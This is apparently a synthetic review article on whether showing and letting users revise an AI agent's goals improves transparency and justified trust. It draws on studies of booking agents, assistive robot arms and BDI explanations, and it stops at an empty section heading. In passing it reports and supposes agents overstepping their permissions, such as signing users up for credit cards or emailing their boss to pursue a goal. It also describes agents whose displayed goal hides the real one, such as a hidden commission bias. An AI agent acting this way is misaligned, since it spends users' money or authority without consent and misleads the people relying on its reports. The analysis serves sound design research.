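# Letting users inspect and revise an AI agent's goals: effects on transparency and trust

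## Goals, transparency and trust: the terms and the argument

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward some end, with limited step-by-step instruction. Some agents show users their goals, explain their actions by those goals, and let users change or negotiate them. The argument for this design is that a person who can inspect and correct an agent's goals seems to have better grounds for trusting it than a person who sees only its results. Whether that is true depends on several assumptions that are easy to confuse with one another, and on terms that researchers use in more than one sense.

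Agents also differ widely in how they work. A planning system searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal written in a formal language. A robot acts through a body. In an LLM agent, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) makes the decisions and can use tools such as a web browser or a payment service.

### One request, several goals

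Suppose a user types to an assistant, "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon on Friday." Agents that take such requests are already on the market. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants. *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* (The Paypers) describes a live transaction in which an agent found, booked and paid for a flight and obtained the ticket within a single conversation. But *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (Islands) reports that on 11 November 2026 United Airlines announced it would block third-party agents from making reservations for customers, warning among other things that their actions "may result in unintended purchases". Unintended purchases can result from several different failures, and distinguishing them requires several terms.

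The user's goal is what the person wants. Here the user wants to attend a wedding on Saturday morning, arrive rested, bring a suitcase, and spend no more than necessary. The typed request includes only part of this.

The stated goal is the goal the agent reports that it is pursuing, either directly or through its interface. For example, the screen might read "Goal: lowest total price to Lisbon, Friday".

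An agent's operative goal is the one that actually guides its choices, and it shows in what the agent does when circumstances change. Suppose one airline charges 90 euros plus 60 for a suitcase, and another charges 120 with the suitcase included. An agent that minimises the total price picks the second airline. If the agent picks the first, and keeps picking it however high the suitcase fee rises, its operative goal is the lowest advertised fare, even if the screen states a different goal. The mismatch need not be deliberate, since one developer may have written the label and another the ranking rule. Agreement between the stated goal and the operative goal is called faithfulness.

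A plan is the set of steps the agent is to take to reach the goal. If a train would get the user to the wedding just as well, "fly on Friday" belongs to the plan, even though it looks like a goal in the request. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a way to sort such items. Asking "why?" of an item leads up to the broader objective it serves, and asking "how?" leads down to the steps that achieve it. The same item can therefore be both a step toward the wedding and a goal for the search. A user who swaps one airline for another changes the plan but may leave the goal unchanged.

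Finally, a permission concerns what the agent may do while pursuing a goal. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, imagine an agent that is told to book a flight and also signs the user up for a new credit card because the card brings a better deal. In another example, an agent planning a holiday on a budget emails the user's boss to ask for a raise. Both actions serve the goal, so a user who had inspected it beforehand would have found nothing wrong. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that users often make the outcome they want far more explicit than the authority they are handing over. Someone may be happy for the agent to gather information and still expect to make the consequential decisions. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) argues that users of an agent that acts must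 ask whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether its output is correct.

A system can also have a precise permission without any record of the user's goal. In the transaction that The Paypers described, the customer approved one booking at one price, and the payment system would have stopped a charge that didn't match that approval. But the check used no information about the wedding, so it would have allowed payment for a flight landing on Saturday afternoon if the customer had approved that flight by mistake.

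### Why users' goals are hard to write down

It is hard for a user to state a whole goal at the start, partly because of the languages available for stating it. Planning research has languages in which the user lists logical conditions that must hold at the end. Bansal and colleagues point out that these are precise but unnatural to use and limited in what they can express, while ordinary language is easy to use but ambiguous. The more basic difficulty is in the goals themselves, and Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft trace it to three properties of human goals.

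Goals are hierarchical. Someone may travel to Lisbon to attend a wedding, and may attend the wedding to mend a friendship. Goals also form a network more than a tree, since one step can advance one goal and impede another. For example, leaving at five in the morning saves money but ruins the night's sleep.

Goals are partly latent, meaning that people have not expressed some of them and may not even know them. The user may discover that a long layover is unacceptable only after seeing an itinerary that includes one. Goals also change during the work. If every Friday fare is high, the user may decide to leave on Thursday and see some of the city, which gives the trip a different purpose.

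They propose making goals "an explicit representational layer" between people, AI systems and organisations. This layer would be a lasting, structured record, replacing the scattered hints that an assistant now picks up from individual requests. For each goal, the record would contain answers to seven questions (what, who, who else, when, where, why and how) and show whether the goal is still active and how it has changed. It would also separate goals the user has endorsed from those the system has inferred.

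That last distinction matters in the flight example, because an assistant might infer from three earlier bookings that the user likes early departures, when those flights were just the cheap ones. Molinaro and colleagues note that such evidence is about the past, while a goal concerns what the person wants next. They therefore propose that the system present inferred goals as candidates for the user to accept, amend or reject, and keep visible any interpretation that materially changes the result. They also warn that a user who must approve every update will soon find the record a burden.

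The article is a proposal written with office work in mind, and it does not claim that the layer would guarantee good behaviour. An agent can hold an accurate record of a goal and still act against it, so the article describes the layer as infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to it. In the terms used above, a better record of the user's goal improves the stated goal but leaves open what the operative goal is.

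### Transparency, explanation and negotiation

Goal transparency is how well a user can identify an agent's operative goals from what is shown. By this definition, displaying a goal does not by itself make an agent transparent, because a false or empty label can leave the user knowing less than before.

An explanation is an account of why the agent took one action and not another. The explanations discussed here cite a goal, as in "I chose the 120-euro fare because you asked for the lowest total price." An explanation concerns a particular choice that the agent has made or is about to make, whereas a goal display can stay on the screen throughout.

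Goal negotiation is an exchange in which user and agent propose, question and revise goals until they adopt one set. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish three situations that call for different kinds of dialogue. Uncertainty about a fact, such as whether the user has a suitcase for a trip, calls for inquiry. Competing proposals for the same end, such as taking the train or the plane, call for deliberation. Conflicting interests may require negotiation, as when the user wants the cheapest seats and a travelling companion refuses to change planes.

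All of this assumes that information passes in both directions. Bansal and colleagues, at Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, build on common ground, a term from the study of conversation for the shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two parties need to understand each other. They say the user needs to tell the agent what to achieve, which preferences to respect, and what to do differently next time. The agent needs to tell the user what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused, and whether it achieved the goal.

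One of their examples shows how the first item can go wrong. A user gives an agent a destination, preferred airlines and meeting times for a business trip. The agent treats the trip as a holiday and books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meeting. To catch the error, the user would have needed to see the purpose the agent had assumed, because the destination and dates would have looked correct.

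Bansal and colleagues add four difficulties that affect all communication between user and agent: helping the user verify the agent's behaviour, keeping that behaviour consistent, choosing how much detail to give, and deciding which past interactions still count. Users need detail to verify what an agent has done, but too much can make the agent less transparent in practice. In another example, an agent that manages social media accounts reports every draft and scheduling change, and the user overlooks the important notice among dozens of others. They suggest that agents should seek permission before actions that are expensive, irreversible or likely to violate the user's preferences, and perhaps go ahead with the rest.

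### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives the most useful definition of trust for this subject: the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. This definition ties trust to goals and excludes cases where nothing is at stake. If the user can cancel the Lisbon ticket at no cost and has all afternoon to rebook, they have little need to trust the agent.

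Reliance is what the user does with the agent, such as delegating to it, accepting its proposals or overriding them. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. How often people delegate to an agent is therefore an uncertain guide to how much they trust it.

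An agent's trustworthiness is the property that would justify trusting it, and it does not depend on what the user feels. Lee and See describe cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned. They did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. These operators trusted the controllers too little, at least if the controllers were as capable as Lee and See's account implies.

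It also matters what a person trusts an agent to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) hold that trust in AI is always trust that the system will keep to a particular contract, and that anyone who discusses such trust should state the contract. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly distinguishes competence trust, which is trust that an assistant has the skills for the job, from alignment trust, which is trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. Inspecting goals bears mainly on alignment trust, since an agent may have exactly the goal the user wants and still make a mistake such as entering the wrong date.

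Even trust in a trustworthy agent can have the wrong basis. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a well-funded product that has both a polished interface and an accurate model. If the user trusts the product because of its interface, that trust would survive a decline in accuracy. They call such trust unwarranted, even where it does no harm. Trust is warranted only if trustworthiness causes it, and their test is whether a change in the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. A goal display is part of the interface, so the test here is whether the user's trust would fall if the operative goal got worse while the display stayed the same.

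### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case for inspectable and revisable goals can be set out in full.

1. The user understands the goal shown.
2. The goal shown is the operative one.
3. The user's revisions take effect and last.
4. No other goal that matters to the user is left out.
5. The user's trust follows what the user learns.

Therefore the user's trust is justified.

In the conclusion, "justified" trust means that the agent's goals deserve the trust and that the user trusts the agent for that reason. This is a stricter condition than appropriate trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate, in the sense of matching the agent's trustworthiness, without being caused by it, as when a user makes a lucky guess. The conclusion covers only trust in the agent's goals, and the agent's competence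 has to be judged separately.

Each premise is needed. If the user takes "lowest price" to include the suitcase but the agent applies it only to the fare, the user is trusting a goal that the agent does not have. If the label reads "total price" but the agent chooses by advertised fare, the user can understand the label and still learn nothing about the agent. If the user adds "arrive before ten in the evening" and the agent drops the condition when the first search fails, the user is relying on a correction that no longer applies. If the agent also favours airlines that pay commission to its provider (the company or person that builds or deploys it), everything on the screen may be true, but the user still lacks the fact that would have changed the decision. Finally, the user's trust is sound only by accident if it comes merely from the agent having a goal panel and would have been just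 as strong with a bad goal in the panel.

The argument allows for justified trust without disclosure. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish trust that comes from understanding a system's reasoning from trust that comes from observing its behaviour. A traveller whose assistant has booked forty good flights has some reason to trust it with the next one, even without having seen its goals, if the next trip is similar to the others.

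The premises also require different kinds of evidence. Researchers can use experiments with human participants to test whether users understand a displayed goal and whether their trust changes with what they learn. To test whether the displayed goal drives the agent and whether a revision lasts, they have to change the circumstances and observe what the agent does. Users' trust ratings cannot answer either of these last two questions. An omitted goal is even harder to find, because the investigator must know both what the user would care about and what the provider has built in.

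## Displaying what an agent is trying to do

The argument's first premise is that the user understands the goal shown. That understanding depends partly on what the display contains. The assistant booking the flight to Lisbon could show its current goal, "lowest total price", or its guess at what the user wants, such as "you are travelling for work". It could also show its confidence in each possible reason for the trip, perhaps 70 per cent for work and 30 per cent for a holiday, or the outcome it expects, such as arrival at 23:40 with a one in ten chance of a missed connection.

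Each item the agent displays helps the user catch a different mistake. If the agent shows its guess at the purpose of a trip, the user can see when it has mistaken a business trip for a holiday. A user who sees only the arrival time may notice that the plan is bad without learning why the agent chose it.

### Three levels, and a view of the user

A group at the US Army Research Laboratory supplied the framework behind many experiments on such displays. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define an agent's transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. They sort the information into three levels. For a robot that carries supplies to a meeting point, the levels might look like this:

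- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions: "Heading for the meeting point by the northern track."
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it is taking into account: "Time has priority over battery, and the southern track is blocked."
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely success is, and how uncertain those forecasts are: "Arrival in 12 minutes with 40 per cent battery, give or take 10."

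The levels correspond to the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together, and projects what will happen next. In Endsley's theory each stage builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues don't require this of a display, so their levels are closer to three kinds of content than to successive stages. An operator in a hurry, for example, may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome, not the reasoning.

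The original model has no obvious place for the agent's guess at the user's goal, because all three levels describe the agent. Lyons's *Being Transparent about Transparency* provides one by distinguishing two kinds of information. Robot-to-human information is what the system needs to present to the user about itself and its work. Robot-of-human information shows what the system has registered about the user and about their teamwork. A supply robot gives robot-of-human information when it displays its guess about what the soldiers around it are doing, as does an assistant that shows which tasks it expects the user to handle.

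When a robot guesses what a user wants and acts on that guess, the inferred goal also becomes the robot's own. From a single label, such as "The user wants the cup," the user can then see whether the robot has misunderstood them and why it makes its next movement.

### When a robot arm follows a wrong guess

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while a software controller adds assistance. To help, the controller has to work out which object the person is reaching for. These arms can assist people with motor impairments, who would otherwise have to control many joints with a device that moves in only a few directions.

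Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, describe the usual method. The controller keeps a list of candidate goals and a belief over them, meaning a probability for each. It picks the likeliest goal, computes the movement that would lead there, and blends this with the user's command:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the user's command, u_r is the controller's, and u is the movement the arm makes. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the controller's confidence in its guess.

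In an invented example, a cup stands on the left of a table and a bottle on the right, with the gripper between them. The user wants the cup, but the controller currently assigns a 70 per cent probability to the bottle and 30 per cent to the cup. For simplicity, let α equal the probability of the leading goal, 0.7. The user pushes left at 5 centimetres a second and the controller steers right at the same speed. Counting right as positive, u = 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 5 = 2, so the arm moves away from the cup at 2 centimetres a second while the user is pushing towards it.

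The push is also evidence about the user's goal. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, update the belief by Bayes' rule. The controller multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would move the joystick this way, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a firm push to the left is four times as likely from a person who wants the cup as from a person who wants something else. The cup's probability rises from 30 to 63 per cent, the controller changes its goal, and the arm moves left at the full 5 centimetres a second.

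A hesitant push has much less effect. A user who is unsure what the arm is doing might push left at 1 centimetre a second, and a push that weak might be only 1.2 times as likely from someone who wants the cup. The cup's probability rises to 34 per cent, so the bottle is still the controller's goal, and the arm continues to the right at almost 3 centimetres a second.

A display isn't a term in the formula, but it can change the user's input, u_h. The user can't tell from the movement alone whether the arm is heading for the bottle, going round an obstacle or smoothing out shaky joystick input. If the user wants the cup and the screen shows a box around the bottle, they know that the guess is wrong and have reason to push firmly. If the box is around the cup, they can relax.

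Designers can also reduce the effect of a wrong guess by limiting α. Mullen and colleagues fixed it at 0.4, which gives the user's command more weight than the controller's. In the first case above, the arm would then move towards the cup at 1 centimetre a second despite the wrong guess. However, this limit also means the controller can contribute less when its guess is right.

Their controller also weighs all the candidate goals by their probabilities instead of committing to the likeliest one, so with two equally likely objects it steers between them. A display that boxed only the likeliest object would misrepresent this controller when another object was almost as likely. Mullen and colleagues therefore distinguish communicating intent, which is where the robot currently plans to go, from communicating inference, which includes the alternatives it is still considering. They showed the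 likely paths in an augmented-reality headset and added a wristband that squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance, with the vibration indicating which way to push. In their user study, where participants also had another task to do, the combination reduced the time they spent watching the robot and kept them from continuing to teach it after it had inferred the goal.

A large part of a display's value is that it helps people know when they can stop guiding the robot. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) showed people the robot's belief as percentages in half of the trials and had them judge from its motion in the other half. When they could see the percentages, the 25 online participants were more likely to let the robot continue by itself, and the ten people who operated a real arm gave it less input overall. Hoegerman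 and colleagues also conclude that a display makes people more likely to intervene when the robot's guess is wrong, but this claim has weaker support because the statistical tests they report for these two studies concern letting the robot continue and total input.

If a display changes how people use the joystick, the controller should interpret the joystick differently. Hoegerman and colleagues rewrote the learning rule so that a push counts partly as evidence against the displayed goal. While the user leaves the joystick alone, the controller raises its share of control step by step. Twelve people then used the arm for three kitchen tasks, such as fetching the salt and putting it back. They needed fewer inputs with the new rule than with the old one, whether or not the old one came with a display. The new rule depends on users reading the screen, because the controller treats letting go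 as agreement even when the user is just distracted.

### One controller, six conditions

Belsare and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the display from the effect of a particular robot and its learning rule, which none of the work above does. They kept the controller fixed and changed only what participants saw or heard. They recruited 25 people on a university campus, with an average age of 28, to operate a seven-jointed arm with a game controller. Everyone practiced with all six conditions, then used each in two tasks, in random order.

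In the shelving task, participants put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the harder sorting task, they had to recycle a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can in a set order, from among six objects in a cluttered space. After each task they chose the condition they preferred.

| Condition | What the participant saw or heard | Preferred in shelving | Preferred in sorting |
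|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | No assistance and no goal inference | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without display | Only the arm's movement | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse audio | The name of the inferred object, spoken when it changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich audio | The name and confidence of each candidate above 40 per cent | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the likeliest object | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes, names and confidence scores for all candidates | 52% | 16% |

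The main measure was agreement, the share of time in which the controller's inferred goal matched the goal the task required. In both tasks, all four kinds of feedback improved agreement over assistance without a display. The researchers found no significant differences among the four. A box around one object, or one spoken word, was enough to improve agreement, and showing the whole belief added no detectable benefit. With 25 participants, the study could have missed a small difference, so the result does not prove that the four displays are equivalent.

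All four also reduced the number of times the inferred goal changed during a trial. Belsare and colleagues treat these changes as a measure of corrective input, because the controller and surroundings were constant, so only the joystick could cause a change. Fewer changes could also mean that users gave up on correcting wrong guesses, but agreement rose at the same time, which makes it more likely that user and controller settled on the right goal sooner.

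The rich audio condition was a weak test of full disclosure because participants heard only the candidates above 40 per cent, which means at most two if the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. The rich visual display is the better test. Thirteen of the 25 participants preferred it for shelving, but only four did for sorting, where twelve chose the single box. Belsare and colleagues attribute the switch to the mental effort of reading many labels in a cluttered scene. One participant had liked the confidence numbers while shelving, but said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

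Trust ratings did not closely follow either agreement or preference. In sorting, the sparse visual display raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. The other three kinds of feedback did not raise trust significantly in that task, although all of them improved agreement. In shelving, none of the four raised trust significantly once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers nevertheless suggest that rich feedback seemed to strengthen trust in simpler settings, but their shelving figures show that people preferred the rich visual display, not that they trusted the robot more.

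The experiment's design limits how far it supports the wider argument. The display used the same estimate as the controller, so the goal shown was necessarily the one the controller was acting on. The experimenters assigned the goals, so participants had no reason to change their minds partway through. Participants also used the arm only once, for about 75 minutes, and Belsare and colleagues leave tests with people who have motor impairments to future work. The experiment does give good evidence that when a system guesses a clear, fixed goal from a short list, showing the guess helps people correct it.

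### What to add once the goal is on the screen

Earlier studies of operators mostly tested the effect of adding reasons, forecasts and uncertainty to displays that already showed the agent's goal or plan, so most did not test the effect of showing the goal itself. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched systematically for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and ended up with 17, a small base for a principle that designers apply to ships, vehicles and military robots.

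The best-known result on performance comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). Participants commanded a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a first and a second plan. Each block had eight missions, and the agent was wrong in three of them because of outside information such as the commander's intent. One block showed basic information about the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added its forecasts and their uncertainty. Performance improved with each addition. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the developers of the three-level model, participants were also best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had all three levels.

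A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, described in the same review, separated uncertainty from the other forecasts. Participants again did best with the fullest display. But in both experiments each display included everything in the previous one, so no one saw forecasts without reasons. Neither experiment therefore tested Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a hurried operator could do without the middle level.

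More information did not always help in experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. Some participants received only the recommendation, some also received a reason such as "dense fog ahead", and some received both and were told how old the report was. When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason alone improved their choices and made them less likely to accept bad advice passively. Adding the age of the report removed this benefit. The review suggests that participants found the age hard to interpret, because an hour-old report of fog could mean that the road was still dangerous or that the fog had lifted. When participants had information about both routes, reasons helped little, and those most prone to complacency did worse.

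In most of these studies, fuller displays did not increase operators' workload, although Chen and colleagues had predicted they would because the operator has more to read. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. In the follow-up, workload also stayed level, but participants took longer to respond. Helldin and colleagues, whose study of an automated classifier is also covered in the 2018 review, found that workload rose and responses slowed. More recently, the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, on systems that steer ships clear of collisions, found effects on operators' awareness and performance but none on mental workload.

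The mixed results may have a plausible explanation in *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, which points out that information can save effort as well as demand it. A robot that explains a delay on the road saves its user from guessing the cause, while a long description or a busy animation gives the user more to process. The net effect then depends on whether the display tells users something they would otherwise have had to work out.

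Understanding has to be measured separately from performance, because an operator can perform well by following good advice without understanding it. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched a simulated environment for threats while monitoring a supply-carrying robot through its display, and answered questions that tested their awareness of the robot. Those who saw its goals, reasons and forecasts understood its reasoning better than those who saw only goals and reasons, although the effect was modest, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. They also predicted its future state better. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain. None of the additions changed how well participants knew the robot's current situation, which even the simplest display showed.

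### Predicting the agent, or feeling able to

The fuller display may have improved participants' predictions partly by giving them some of the answers, since its forecasts included the robot's expected resource use and arrival time. This is useful to an operator, who needs the answer more than the skill of deriving it. But it makes the result weaker evidence that participants understood what drives the robot and could say what it would do in circumstances the display did not cover.

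*Improving robot transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports that a real-time visualisation of a robot's decision-making substantially improved untrained observers' understanding of the robot. A first-person account in The Conversation, apparently from the same group, describes one such experiment. Two groups watched the same video of a robot moving around a room and tracking objects. The second group also saw a live display of the robot's decisions, a kind of heat map showing which processes were active and which steps they led to. This group understood much better what the robot was doing and why.

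They were also twice as sure that the robot was "thinking", which the researchers had not expected. A person can learn from a display which goal a robot is pursuing while also becoming more confident in something the display doesn't establish. If "thinking" suggests to them that the robot would notice an unusual danger or care about the people in the room, they could understand its current behaviour better but predict its other behaviour less accurately.

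Asking people to predict what a system will do is a firmer test of understanding than asking whether they understand it. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which operators had to predict the future state of a robot swarm from one of four displays. Operators predicted most accurately with either a display of every robot's position and heading or a simple ellipse summarising the whole swarm. They did worse with displays that picked out a few leading or evenly spaced robots. As in the robot-arm experiment, a well-chosen summary could match full detail, although these operators were predicting movement, which is easier to draw than a goal.

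People's own ratings can't replace such tests. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Hase and Bansal, which found that the explanations users considered good were not necessarily the ones that helped them predict what a system would do. There is a similar mismatch in Belsare and colleagues' data. At the end of the study, participants said that visual feedback had helped them understand the robot's plan more than spoken feedback had, and that they trusted the robot more with it. Both differences were statistically significant. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two in how often the robot and the user had the same goal. Participants may still have understood more with the visual display, since agreement is only an indirect measure of understanding and nobody asked them to predict the robot's next move. But a designer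 who had only their ratings would have concluded that the screen made them better at correcting the robot than the voice did, which the joystick records don't clearly support.

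## Explaining an action by the goal behind it

Displaying an agent's goal does not explain why it took a particular action. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a user who asks a kitchen robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is close to the table, so the user expects it to fetch the cups first. Instead, it goes to the dishwasher and opens it. The user is puzzled despite having just set the goal.

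An explanation can connect an agent's action to its goal and to the circumstances that led the agent to choose that action, such as a robot being unable to open the dishwasher while holding cups. It is less clear whether this also gives people better grounds for trust.

### Agents that store their reasons

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are the easiest to explain this way because their developers build them from the kinds of reasons people give for their own actions. Beliefs are statements about the world that the agent stores as true. Desires are the outcomes it is supposed to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has committed to. These terms come from the study of human action, but an agent's "belief" may be only a stored entry that the dishwasher is closed.

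Such an agent has a library of plans. Wang and colleagues describe each plan as having a trigger, a condition and a body. When an event matches the trigger and the agent's beliefs satisfy the condition, the agent adopts the plan and works through the steps in its body. A step can be a simple action or a smaller goal with plans of its own, so the goals, plans and actions form a tree with the main goal at the top and actions at the bottom.

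Because the agent's beliefs and goals are stored as symbols, software can log them and later pick out the ones behind a given action, as Sado and colleagues describe. The explanation then comes from the same structure that produced the action, whereas it is an open question whether the reasons a language model gives are its real ones.

### Two questions about a cup of coffee

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent whose goal is to get coffee. The agent has three options. Coffee from the kitchen is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Coffee from Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be in. Coffee from the shop is good but costs money.

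Suppose that Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A user asks, "Why did you take your own card?" To answer, the software starts at that action and works up the tree, collecting three kinds of factors:

1. Goals. Above the action are "get a staff card", "get kitchen coffee" and "get coffee". The first and last are points where the agent chooses between options, and the software leaves them out because the option chosen is more informative. That leaves "get kitchen coffee".
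2. Beliefs. Some conditions had to hold for the action to be possible: a staff card was available, and the agent had its own. Another condition failed and so ruled out an alternative: Ann was not in her office.
3. Preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings. Where an option was open and the agent passed it over, the software infers that it ranked lower. The agent therefore prefers its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

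The full answer has six factors, which is a lot for a question about a staff card. People who ask why an agent did something often have an alternative in mind, and a contrastive explanation gives the reason the agent chose its action over that alternative.

If the user asks, "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?", the software finds the point where the two options diverge, which is "get a staff card". Both options serve the goal of getting kitchen coffee, so that goal can't explain the choice. The software leaves it out, along with Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen coffee. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and prefers using it.

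The answer depends on which alternative the user asks about. If the user asks why the agent took its card instead of going to the shop, the two options branch at the top of the tree, so all six factors remain under Winikoff's rules, including the goal. A contrastive answer therefore mentions a goal only if the alternative would not have served that goal.

The saving is larger in bigger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of at least 20 nodes and compared the full and contrastive explanations for each action and each valid alternative. The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten factors.

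### What users ask for

Researchers already hoped that explanations would lead people to trust agents before this technique existed. For *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) interviewed test users of CALO, an adaptive software assistant. They identified eight themes that affected users' trust and concluded that explanations could address most of the concerns. Such interviews are good evidence of what worries people, but finding out whether explanations remove those worries requires comparing people who receive them with people who don't.

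Later researchers asked whether an agent should explain an action by citing a belief or a goal. In an example from Sado and colleagues, a boy's opening a window can be explained by his belief that someone was outside or by his wish to see who was there. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) compared the two kinds of explanation for a robot's actions, presenting them to children and adults. Adults were more likely than children to prefer explanations that cited goals. Kaptein's dissertation, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, treats such differences as a reason to personalise explanations.

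Adults do not prefer goal-based explanations in every setting, though. Wang and colleagues asked 33 students, researchers and teaching staff to read about surprising actions by a kitchen robot and rate how useful six explanations of each action were. On a scale from 1 to 5, an explanation that gave only the high-level goal scored 1.59, barely more than one that only named the action. One that gave the key circumstances behind the action scored 4.38. Longer lists of the robot's beliefs or intentions scored between 3.3 and 3.9.

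The goal may have scored low because participants had already been told in each scenario which household task the robot was doing, so they probably learned little from the high-level goal. A goal is more informative when the user doesn't know it or has it wrong, and this survey wasn't designed to test those cases.

The more an action surprised survey participants, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Each additional point of surprise, again on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds by 3.3. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a robot that, for each action, keeps a list of what the user expects it to do next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains the action and adds it, so the user doesn't get the same explanation twice.

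### Explanations compared with none

Winikoff's study also included an experiment with the comparison that the CALO interviews lacked. Participants recruited online read about a robot making pancakes and a drone helping with search and rescue, in three scenarios each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations, and a third none. The software generated the explanations, and Winikoff put them into English by hand.

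The analysis included 104 of the 161 responses. Thirty participants were excluded because they failed at least one attention check, and another 27 because they answered the short and long questions about trust inconsistently. The second exclusion is sizeable given that trust was one of the main outcomes.

| Measure | Contrastive against full explanation | Explanation against none |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Contrastive higher for both systems | No significant difference |
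| Confidence that the system acted correctly | Contrastive higher in two of six scenarios | Full explanation lower than none in two of six; contrastive no different from none |
| Self-rated understanding | Contrastive higher in one of six scenarios | Not compared |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference | Not compared |
| Preference when shown both | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, neither in two | Not compared |

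Neither contrastive nor full explanations did better than no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.33 and 3.5 without any explanation. With full explanations the medians were 3.0 and 3.17, although the article is inconsistent about which belongs to which system. Winikoff writes that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but that difference was not statistically significant. Full explanations did significantly reduce confidence that the system had done the right thing.

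The result for understanding is weak because it rests on people's own ratings, and only one of six scenarios showed a difference (p = 0.041). If the kind of explanation had no effect, six independent tests at the usual threshold would still produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time.

The wording of the scenarios helps explain why preferences were split. In one scenario, the drone's battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. Winikoff's contrastive explanation was that the drone flew there instead of charging because it was not at the station. The full explanation included the low battery, which is surely what most people would want to know, and participants preferred it. The contrastive explanation was correct but addressed an alternative that few participants probably had in mind. Winikoff concludes that users should be able to name the alternative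 themselves.

In all six scenarios, the full explanation mentioned a goal or task and the contrastive one didn't, so participants trusted the systems more when the explanation left the goal out. Mentioning the goal probably wasn't what lowered their trust, because the full explanations were also longer and more repetitive, but the experiment can't separate these effects. Still, it doesn't support the idea that citing a goal raises trust.

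Winikoff cites a 2019 study in which Kaptein and colleagues tested a health-support application for children with type 1 diabetes. Participants who received explanations were less likely to follow the application's recommendations. The researchers speculated that hearing things they already knew put participants off. Less reliance is not always bad, since a child who understands a suggestion may have a good reason to decline it.

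### Explaining only the difference

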